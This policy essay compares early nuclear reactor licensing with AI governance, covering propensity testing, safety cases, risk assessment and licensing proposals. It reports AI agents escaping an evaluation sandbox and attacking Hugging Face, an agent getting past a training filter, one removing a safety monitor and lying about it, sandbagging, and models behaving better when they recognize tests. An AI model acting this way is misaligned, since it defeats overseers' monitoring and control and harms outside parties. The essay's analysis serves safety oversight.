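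The NRC needs staff to do independent reviews, and it is losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's budget for 2027 would cut almost 200 more positions.

Trump's White House order also cut the Safeguards Committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law requires, and told it to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reported that the NRC narrowed the committee's role that November. The committee's part-time experts should not spend their days on routine amendments, but in 1966 the committee's members raised the problem of melted fuel while reviewing Dresden III, a case that had looked routine.

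## 2023 to 2026: What AI developers can show about alignment, and what rules ask for

While some American officials were revising the rules for nuclear reactors, others were deciding whether to write any for AI. By 2023 companies were selling AI systems that could hold a conversation and write software. The companies could measure much of what each new system was able to do, but they had no comparable way to measure how well it was aligned with their intentions.

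### Capability and propensity

Most of these systems are language models. A developer trains a very large network of adjustable numbers to predict text, then adjusts it by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. No engineer specifies what the resulting model will try to do. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers therefore have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, and that attempts to work it out from the finished model have had limited success.

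Testing a capability is fairly straightforward. Testers give the model a task, and if it succeeds once, they know it can do the task. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools, but testers can always try harder.

A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can delete the records of its work. It might never do so, or do so once in a thousand tasks, or only when the records show a mistake it made. Testers have to create the situations that bring out the behavior without knowing what they are.

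The model may also recognize that it is in a test. Suppose it recognizes a fraction a of the tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes all N tests, only (1 − a) × N of them were informative, and the 3/N rule becomes:

upper limit on the rate of misbehavior ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × N)

After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is about one in 3,300 if the model recognized none of the tests, one in 2,700 if it recognized a fifth of them, and one in 33 if it recognized 99%. The testers don't know what share the model recognized, so they don't know which limit applies. Even a limit of one in 3,300 would allow about 3,000 incidents a day at a company whose agents carried out ten million tasks a day.

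### What tests have shown

Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published figures on this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They looked for covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it, or withholding information the user needed. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about a short set of principles against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

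But awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. When the researchers changed this awareness, a model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was being tested and more if it did not. So some of the improvement may have come from models getting better at recognizing tests.

If a model recognized 20.6% of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean a true rate of 0.5%, which would be a tolerable error. But researchers detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, so they miss any suspicion it doesn't write down.

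Developers rely heavily on this written reasoning and often use a second model to monitor it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. When reasoning is harder to read, a model might appear to recognize fewer tests while actually recognizing more. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November that he expected current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them.

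Tests of capability may have a similar weakness. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a November newsletter, covered a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model can do a task but holds back, testers will underestimate it. A good score would show that the model can do the task, but testers may never get one.

### What happened outside the tests

Several incidents in 2026 provided evidence that nobody had planned to collect. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation that tested whether agents could break into computer systems. Some of the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

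METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them, not to steal the answers. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reported that the episode caused little tangible damage, but that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later cited it as a warning.

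The agents were in a test that rewarded breaking into computers, so the attack is weak evidence of how often a model would do such a thing in ordinary office work. It is stronger evidence against estimating a group's risk by testing agents alone and assuming they act independently. If each agent joined an unauthorized attack once in 1,000 trials when tested alone, and the agents were independent, 1,200 of them would produce about one attacker. But copies of a model share weaknesses, and these copies were also in contact. The result was a common-cause failure, like the one at Browns Ferry, where a fire disabled every emergency pump for a reactor.

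On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, the Press Trust of India reported, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. In October, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

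The shelved release is the best evidence that propensity tests can be useful. The tests revealed a fault before the model was public, and the company gave up the launch because of it. By early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* called the latest frontier model. No American law specified how reliably either model had to stay within its scope, so OpenAI chose the standard for both.

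### What companies have promised

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, the company writes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

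Those reports can include evidence about alignment, and readers outside the company can criticize it, but Anthropic decides what evidence is enough. Mowshowitz has often praised the reports for revealing embarrassing facts. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he nevertheless doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California law that is separate from the policy it actually uses.

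OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed in the fall to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. Anthropic has brought in METR. This helps because an evaluator who can see the training process does not have to judge from the finished model alone. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have received less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

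On November 30 both companies went further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers demonstrate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wanted the first criterion to be monitorability, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing and why. It conceded that its models had become harder to monitor.

Pachocki had suggested a week earlier how to define such thresholds. He proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns a probability pᵢ to each word or fragment that actually comes next, the logarithm of its perplexity over n fragments is:

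L = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

A lower score is better. OpenAI gives GPT-3.5 a score of 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, this means that the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of 37%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's score of 0.91 corresponds to 40%. A model that scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%, began solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

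Perplexity is attractive because developers can measure it. But it tracks only the growth of capability, which leaves the difficult judgment to the milestone. Pachocki himself listed weaknesses in the measure. Developers test on different data, and a model that reasons at length before answering can become more capable without its perplexity falling. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity is a good candidate for one such metric.

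Amodei preferred to slow the process directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and said it had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. A waiting period gives evaluators time to examine a model, but someone still has to decide what they must find.

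### What the rules require

No rule or policy in force by the end of 2026 requires a developer to show that a model misbehaves less often than a stated rate. The table compares the main rules and policies, along with one bill.

| Rule or policy | Status | What developers do | Evidence about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Company policy since February 2026 | Publish safety roadmaps and risk reports | Anthropic decides what is enough |
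| EU rules for general-purpose models | Law, with a voluntary code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks | The code covers propensities, but developers set their own limits |
| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Some deception by a model counts as an incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent compliance audit every year | No pass mark |
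| California SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Could seek certification from private bodies approved by the state | Left to the certifying bodies |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, September 2026 | Adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No pass mark |

The European rules come closest to requiring evidence about alignment. Companies can follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires every signatory with a powerful enough model to assess the risk of loss of control, and it lists a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, among the sources of risk. Signatories must also define which levels of risk they will accept and explain why. European officials can therefore ask for evidence about alignment, but they have no common standard for rejecting it.

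Under SB 53, a California company must report it if its model deceives it in a way that undermines its controls and makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception. If companies comply, regulators will gradually build a record of failures, which the AEC lacked in the 1950s. The law requires companies to report such behavior but not to find it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI rules in the rest of the country and abroad.

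The Illinois audits address a different weakness, that nobody outside a company checks whether it does what it promised. But an auditor testing compliance can only compare what the company did with what it was required to do. If a company has promised to test for deception without saying what result would stop a release, it can pass the audit whatever the test results are.

Federal measures are voluntary. Tam lists in *United States* a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House accord, which the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump. In July, as officials were finishing the evaluation framework, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary. Members of Congress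 from both parties have proposed mandatory audits, evaluations before release, and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Congress has not passed any of these bills.

### How a safety case is built

If a regulator cannot specify a test, it can ask the developer for an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in several industries took up the method after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because following design rules did not force companies to think about the safety of the whole system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain how a developer could write one for a language model:

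1. The developer defines the scope: which model, who can use it, what safeguards surround it, and how long the argument remains valid.
2. It sets an objective. In their illustration, the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in 10 million per year.
3. It breaks the objective into smaller claims. The illustration uses an inability argument, that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts choose dangerous capabilities as red lines, and the developer claims that the model falls short of each one.
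4. It attaches evidence to every claim, such as test results, reports from outsiders who tried to break the safeguards, and forecasts of how much better tools could improve the model.

An independent reviewer then examines the case, and a regulator or the company's board decides. The reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until the case is convincing. If the model improves by more than the case allowed for, the developer needs a new one.

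Buhl and colleagues did not claim that their illustration would be sound. Nothing in it connects the red lines to the objective of one in 10 million a year, which is the limit that the AEC's staff applied to failed shutdowns in 1973. A model that fails a test of weapons knowledge is probably safer than one that passes, but no result on such a test can be translated into a chance of one in 10 million.

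The inability argument also stops working as models improve. After that, a developer can argue that its safeguards would stop a dangerous model, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. The second argument is a claim about alignment. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

Anthropic tried a partial version in 2025, in a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work. The argument relied partly on tests of the model's behavior and partly on the model's limited ability to carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible and, like the Materials Testing Reactor's designers in the 1950s, gave no figure. A more capable model would weaken the second part of the argument, which would then have to rely more on the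 behavior tests.

Confidence in an argument also falls as it depends on more claims. If a case depends on ten independent claims and reviewers are 99% sure of each, they should be only about 90% sure of the conclusion. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, they must be 99.99% sure of each claim. This calculation no longer holds if several of the claims depend on the same mistaken assumption, such as that the model did not recognize the tests.

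Touzet and colleagues add that developers writing a safety case often replace a claim they cannot test with a related one they can. They also cite a criticism by Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer, that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson thought safety cases would work better if the writers tried to show that the system was unsafe. OpenAI has moved some way toward this. It adopted safety cases for training as well as release in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), and Pachocki wants developers to agree on standards for red-teaming safety cases, which means attacking the argument, before they first use a model.

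### Putting probabilities on AI

Touzet and colleagues want developers to estimate risk as well as argue about it. They object that most companies stop at measuring capability, which is only one input to a risk estimate. They propose that developers use PRA's event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk of each path to harm.

Wisakanto and colleagues made the most direct attempt to transfer PRA, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They start with a list of a model's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world. They then trace paths forward from each to possible harms, and backward from each harm to possible causes. For the likelihood of a path they suggest:

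P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

As a made-up example, if a model has a 50% chance of being able to help with a certain attack, someone has a 2% chance of using it that way within a year, and the attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, the risk is one in 1,000 a year. Wisakanto and colleagues do not trust such a figure to be exact, so they sort likelihoods into nine broad bands and harms into six, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and look up the level of risk in a grid.

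Broad bands are sensible here because if each of the three factors could be wrong by a factor of 10 and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 54. The formula also suits misuse by people better than misalignment. For misalignment, the middle term becomes the model's propensity to act against its developers, which tests cannot yet measure precisely.

Some researchers have tried to estimate the terms with structured expert judgment. Malcolm Murray (2025) showed cybersecurity experts progressively harder tasks that a language model could solve, and asked how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. Luca Righetti (2025) combined historical studies, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate how far a model might raise the risk of bioterrorism. Both methods turn a test score into an estimate that a regulator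 could compare with a limit. But the experts' disagreements carry over into the estimates, and few of those experts can have seen an attack of the kind in question.

Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that because language models are general-purpose, nobody can list every path to harm, and analysts have to concentrate on those that seem most important. The estimates could also get worse as models improve, if the models routinely hide what they can do or score so high on existing tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Touzet and colleagues want deterministic guarantees for the gravest risks, as in nuclear power, but concede that today's models are too opaque to support them. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove mathematically.

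They suggest one way to use the results. Regulators would require developers to model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the estimates with fixed limits before certifying a release. Carnegie Endowment (2024) advised policymakers not to wait for methods this mature. It recommended rules that encourage companies to keep revising their risk management, and suggested that critics check how often companies do so and whether they eventually resolve the open questions they list.

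### Calls for licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licenses. Six days later he and two colleagues wrote that the most powerful systems would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with powers to inspect and audit. The comparison is loose, because the IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license the reactors.

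Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing body that September. Their 2025 bill would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program before release. As with the AEC, an agency with a stake in the technology would review its safety.

Anthropic took up the idea in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the regulator he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before the aircraft fly. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's proposal would cover only large businesses, for example those with over $500 million in AI revenue, that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It would let a government agency block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable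 risk.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. That suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford licensing more easily than small ones, though the size threshold would exempt most small companies.

Amodei's November essay extended the proposed power to block a model's release to cover training as well. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, describes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed private testers. The authorities could stop training or release if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. In September, Amodei had suggested that a model reaching such a checkpoint should advance only with evidence of specific safety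 properties.

Lorica (2026), who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, considers it practical in principle to evaluate models before developers use them to build successors. But in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, he asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, and argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Verification works best for things like computing power, waiting periods and who has access to a model. It does not settle Lorica's questions, because an inspector can confirm that a developer ran every required test without knowing whether the results show that the model is aligned.

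Congress may take up the question in 2027. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. If all of them supported a licensing bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is probably achievable. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a bill that could win that many votes might be too weak to be much use. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress.

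## Which parts of early reactor licensing could apply to AI, and which could not

If Congress created a licensing agency for AI, its reviewers would be in about the same position as the AEC's reviewers in 1954, with companies seeking approval and nobody able to calculate the risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of them deal with the early history of the bomb, arms races or international bodies, and only about seven discuss domestic safety regulation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that civilian reactors are the better comparison, because AI and nuclear power are both useful technologies that could fail catastrophically by accident.

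The table sets the AEC's main practices beside the closest thing that AI developers have.

| AEC practice | What it relied on | Closest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed worst accident | A known amount of radioactive material | A limit on what a model can do or reach | Nothing physical limits the harm |
| Distance | Miles of thinly populated land | Isolated training, few users | Harm does not weaken as it travels |
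| Several layers of protection | Barriers of different kinds | Training, monitors, access limits, human review | Several layers may depend on similar models |
| Permit to build, then license to operate | No radiation danger before fuel arrives | Approval of training, then of release | Danger can begin during training |
| Safety margins | Measured pressures, temperatures and flows | Stopping short of a dangerous test score | Scores do not measure harm |
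| Research as a condition of approval | Experiments on fuel and cooling | Research on monitoring and alignment | Results may not hold for the next model |

### A worst accident needs an upper limit

The AEC's reviewers did not know how a reactor would fail, but they knew that even if every barrier failed, it could not release more radioactive material than it held. That amount depended on the reactor's power and how long it had run.

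An AI model has no such fixed stock of harm. The damage it can do depends partly on what people connect it to, and a company can limit that. If n copies of a model are at work, each can do damage at a rate of at most r, and somebody stops them all after a time t, the loss cannot exceed:

L = n × r × t

Suppose a company uses 200 copies of an AI model to pay its bills, lets each copy spend up to $500 an hour, and checks the accounts every eight hours. The most it can lose between checks is $800,000, regardless of the model's goals. This calculation, like the Safeguards Committee's 1948 distance rule, does not require an estimate of how likely an accident is.

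An access limit works only as long as the AI system cannot get around its permissions. OpenAI believed that it had isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An access limit therefore serves the same purpose as a reactor's containment building, and reviewers who rely on it are assuming that it will hold, as the AEC assumed about containment in its siting guides.

If a model's access controls failed, only a limit on its capability would still protect people. A model that can't help anyone carry out a cyberattack adds little to that danger however widely it spreads. Reviewers could assume the worst about such a model and still approve it quickly. The NRC has proposed a similar approach for very small reactors. *NRC Part 57*, a newsletter post by genathekernel about the proposed rule, reports that developers would have to show that even the worst credible release stays below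 the dose limit outside the site, but would not have to analyze a long catalog of increasingly unlikely accidents.

The method gives no useful answer for the most capable models. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left in 2026, thinks a major loss of control would do much more harm than a single meltdown, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Reviewers who assumed such an accident would have to refuse every advanced model, just as the AEC would have had to refuse every site if it had assumed all the barriers failed. To approve any, they would have to pick some lesser accident as credible, with very little experience to guide them.

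*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal rules under which government agencies would define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They are modeled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, which depend mainly on how much radioactive material a facility holds. Test scores could serve as a fairly good equivalent measure for cyberattacks, because testers can see whether an attack works. For loss of control, the right level would also depend on what the AI model tends to do, which testers cannot yet measure reliably.

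### Keeping a model away from what it could harm

Distance from a reactor protected people because a radioactive cloud thins out as it travels. Distance doesn't protect people from an AI program that can copy itself intact to another continent. Developers can instead train a model on computers with no outside connections and release it to a small number of users first.

Isolation shares the main advantage of distance, which is that it helps in accidents nobody has foreseen. It is less dependable than distance because it relies on equipment that must work for every hour of training, such as the filter that an OpenAI agent got past in September 2026. It also cannot last as long. A reactor can stay in the desert for its whole life and send its electricity to the city by wire, but an isolated model is useful only for results that people can check before they use them, such as mathematical proofs.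 Most of what customers pay for, like sending messages or changing software, requires contact with the world.

A limited release can reveal common misbehavior but miss rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves at a rate of p per task, the chance of at least one incident in n tasks is about 1 − e^(−pn). Suppose 1,000 users each give the model 50 tasks a day for 30 days, for a total of 1.5 million tasks. If it misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, the company should expect about 15 incidents. If it misbehaves once in 10 million, the company has only a 14% chance of seeing one. After a full release with 10 million tasks a day, it should expect one incident a day at that same rate.

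A pilot uses real tasks, so the model has no artificial test to recognize. That makes a pilot better evidence than any number of laboratory trials with the same result. But it can't show what happens when many more copies are running, and it makes sense only if the worst that could happen to a user is tolerable. The distance rule didn't have these limits because it assumed that the worst accident had already happened.

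Regulators would also have to decide what a model should be kept away from. According to an analysis cited by Kierans and colleagues, companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with extra permissions and out of regulators' sight, to help develop the next systems. A rule that counted only users would treat this as a cautious, limited release, even though the model would be working close to the code, monitors and successor models that its developers most need to protect.

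### Whether the layers would fail together

Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's risk framework, argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories need redundant safeguards so that an occasional human error does not lead to disaster. The Straits Times summarized the essay in *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

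Developers already use several layers of protection. They train a model to behave well, have another model monitor it, restrict what it can access, and ask people to review some of its work. Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden once in 10,000 tasks, the monitor misses one attempt in 100, and the access controls let one in 100 through. If the layers fail independently, a forbidden action succeeds once in 100 million tasks.

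Developers often measure a monitor's performance on examples of misbehavior that they wrote themselves, which may differ from the agent's real attempts. If the agent and the monitor learned from similar data, the agent may do something wrong because it fails to recognize the problem, and the monitor may miss it for the same reason. If the monitor misses 60% of the real attempts, a forbidden action succeeds once in about 1.7 million tasks, 60 times as often as in the first calculation. Adding a second monitor that misses the same attempts would hardly help. The access controls remain as useful as before because they do not depend on a model's judgment.

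Clifford Beck told General Electric in the 1960s that lines of defense should differ in kind, and his advice applies to AI with little change. A regulator could require at least one strong line of defense that contains no AI model. It could also ask developers to test a monitor on real cases of misbehavior.

Engineers can build reliable systems from unreliable parts, but they need the parts to fail separately. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, who had worked on reliable computer systems, wrote that a data center full of AIs offers kinds of redundancy that a single AI does not. Those AIs might not fail separately, though, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face failed together.

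In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Aydin, Cyron and colleagues doubt that added layers can make up for a bad basic design. They cite Chernobyl, where they say external safety devices failed to control an inherently unsafe reactor. That reactor became more reactive when its cooling water boiled, whereas boiling weakens the chain reaction in American water-cooled plants. Today's developers give a model most of its skills first and adjust its values afterwards. Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the training text so that the model learns values from the start, hoping that nobody could then separate its values from its skills.

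The Safeguards Committee likewise preferred reactors that stabilized themselves, such as the small one in Raleigh. But physicists could calculate and test why a reactor slowed down as it heated, and nobody has shown that the proposed training would work. It could also create a new shared weakness, because Aydin and colleagues suggest using existing models to rewrite the text, and every model trained on it might inherit the same faults. They accept that their method may be only one more layer.

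### Approving the training, then the release

The AEC could let a company build a reactor before the safety questions were answered because a reactor without fuel is no radiation hazard. The 1956 Fermi permit depended on this. But an AI model can be dangerous before it is finished. Kierans and colleagues note that a model could escape control or be stolen during development. The agent that got past OpenAI's filter did so during a training run.

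Starting a large training run is therefore closer to loading fuel than to pouring concrete, and the part of the Fermi case worth copying is the AEC's later decision to let the company raise the reactor's power in stages. An AI regulator could check the developer's plans before training, test the model at intervals as it becomes more capable, and review it again before the company uses it internally or releases it. The first check could cover little beyond the developer's security, its monitoring and its promises about when it would stop, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a new model will be able to do.

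David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, draws a related distinction in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* between the risks of inventing a technology and the risks of operating it. He thinks nuclear power is mostly an example of operating risk, and that regulators should look to other fields, such as genetic engineering in the 1970s, for ways to govern invention. Early reactor licensing fits his description only partly, because the first reviewers were judging machines that nobody had built before. But they could do much of that work on paper, whereas AI developers learn what a new model can do mostly by training it.

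Justice Douglas warned in 1961 that money already spent would push the AEC into licensing a finished plant. The sums in AI are far larger. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. The piece argues that such commitments are a powerful incentive against any pause.

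If the AEC had turned down the finished Fermi plant at Lagoona Beach, however, the company would have had a useless reactor. Barring the release of an AI model would waste less, because the developer could use the same data center to train or run another model and would lose only the cost of the training run. A rule that stopped every developer from training larger models would be harder to enforce, because much of the industry's spending assumes that models will keep growing.

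### What a margin would measure

The containment building at Three Mile Island could withstand more pressure than its designers expected. That margin protected against a hydrogen fire as well as the steam they had planned for, because both put pressure on the same walls.

Suppose an AI developer decides that a score of 60% on a test of hacking skill would be dangerous and promises to stop at 50%. That leaves a ten-point margin, but nobody knows how much harm ten points represents, and a margin in hacking skill does not protect against deception.

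A margin does have a clear meaning when it buys time. If a measured capability doubles every T months and the developer tests every t months, the developer must stop training while the capability is still below the danger level by a factor of:

m = 2^(t/T)

If a capability doubles every four months and the developer tests it every three months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, so the developer would have to stop at about 60% of the danger level. This works only if the capability can be measured in a real unit, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, the trend continues, and someone has decided where the danger begins.

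The LessWrong essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* explains why other margins are so hard to set. Its author, an AI safety researcher, worked as a physicist at an engineering company that built equipment that had to work the first time. He writes that such engineers know exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They also have models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts, which they use to work out how much margin and redundancy it needs. No AI developer has a comparable model of alignment.

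Regulators can still require margins in the safeguards around a model. If a company expects its monitors to flag 100 suspicious actions a day and employs enough people to check 500, it has a fivefold margin. Like the strength of a containment building, that margin helps whatever the cause of the trouble, and an inspector can verify it by counting.

### Research before the next approval

A regulator can make research a condition of approval without being able to measure alignment. It could approve one model but require the developer to answer a particular question before training the next. The monitoring milestone that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed would work similarly.

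The AEC kept approving plants while its safety research fell behind. An AI regulator could avoid that mistake by paying for safety tests itself, as the NRC has done since 1975, and by withholding the next approval until it has the results.

The results may also go out of date. The same physics governs large and small water-cooled reactors, although the Idaho cooling tests showed how hard it is to scale up from a model. An alignment method that works on one AI model may fail on its successor for reasons that nobody understands, so developers would probably have to repeat the experiments each time. Records of failures would keep more of their value. Hatz describes a proposal by Ortega that developers should decide in advance which events they must report.

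### A reactor cannot recognize a test

Robinson also warned that AI models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently in use. This is the most serious objection to borrowing from nuclear licensing. Reactor experiments can also mislead engineers, but they do so because of physical differences from the full reactor, such as a smaller core, which engineers can list and study.

A model that is not holding anything back can also surprise its testers. The LessWrong essay compares such a model to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may be 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, in cold rain. More laps of the track will not reveal this. Its author thinks engineers would need a deep understanding of how the system works to predict its behavior in conditions they cannot test, and he doesn't know how to get that understanding.

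Nobody has a full answer to the objection that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, but the objection affects some parts of licensing more than others. It undermines test results and any permit or research finding that depends on watching the model. It matters much less for limits on what a model can access, the number of people available to check its work, or security against theft. Pilot releases and records of real incidents are also less vulnerable than tests, though a model might still behave better when it believes people are watching. A cautious regulator would therefore give more weight to evidence that does not depend on the model's good behavior, and would ask developers how their case would change if the model had recognized every test.

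### Copies and speed

Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024) that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are large, and other countries can fairly easily notice when someone moves them. An AI model is a file, and very little can be done to stop its spread once a developer publishes it. Private companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two, so no government has a monopoly like the one the AEC had on uranium.

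A regulator would have to act before a developer published a model, since it could not revoke the license afterwards. It would have more control over models that stay on the developer's own computers, because the developer can correct or withdraw them. It could also count chips. Klyman and Piliero agree that computing power is one part of AI that governments can control, because few countries make the necessary chips. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect.

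Copies of one design can build up a shared operating record, and AI models do this much faster than reactors. The NRC's proposed microreactor rule would let a company seek approval once for a design and then build it many times. By the 3/N rule, a hundred reactors would have to run for a century without a severe accident to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 3,300 reactor-years. A single day with 10 million AI tasks and no misbehavior would rule out, at the same confidence level, a rate above about one in 3.3 million tasks. The AI figure covers only misbehavior that somebody would notice, and it is weak evidence about a catastrophe that needs unusual circumstances.

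AI is also developing faster than reactors did. The AEC took about three years to turn its first proposed siting criteria into the guides of 1962, and two and a half years to replace its interim cooling limits with final ones. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. But reactors also outgrew safety research in the 1960s, and the record suggests that regulators have to slow approvals when they can't speed up the research.

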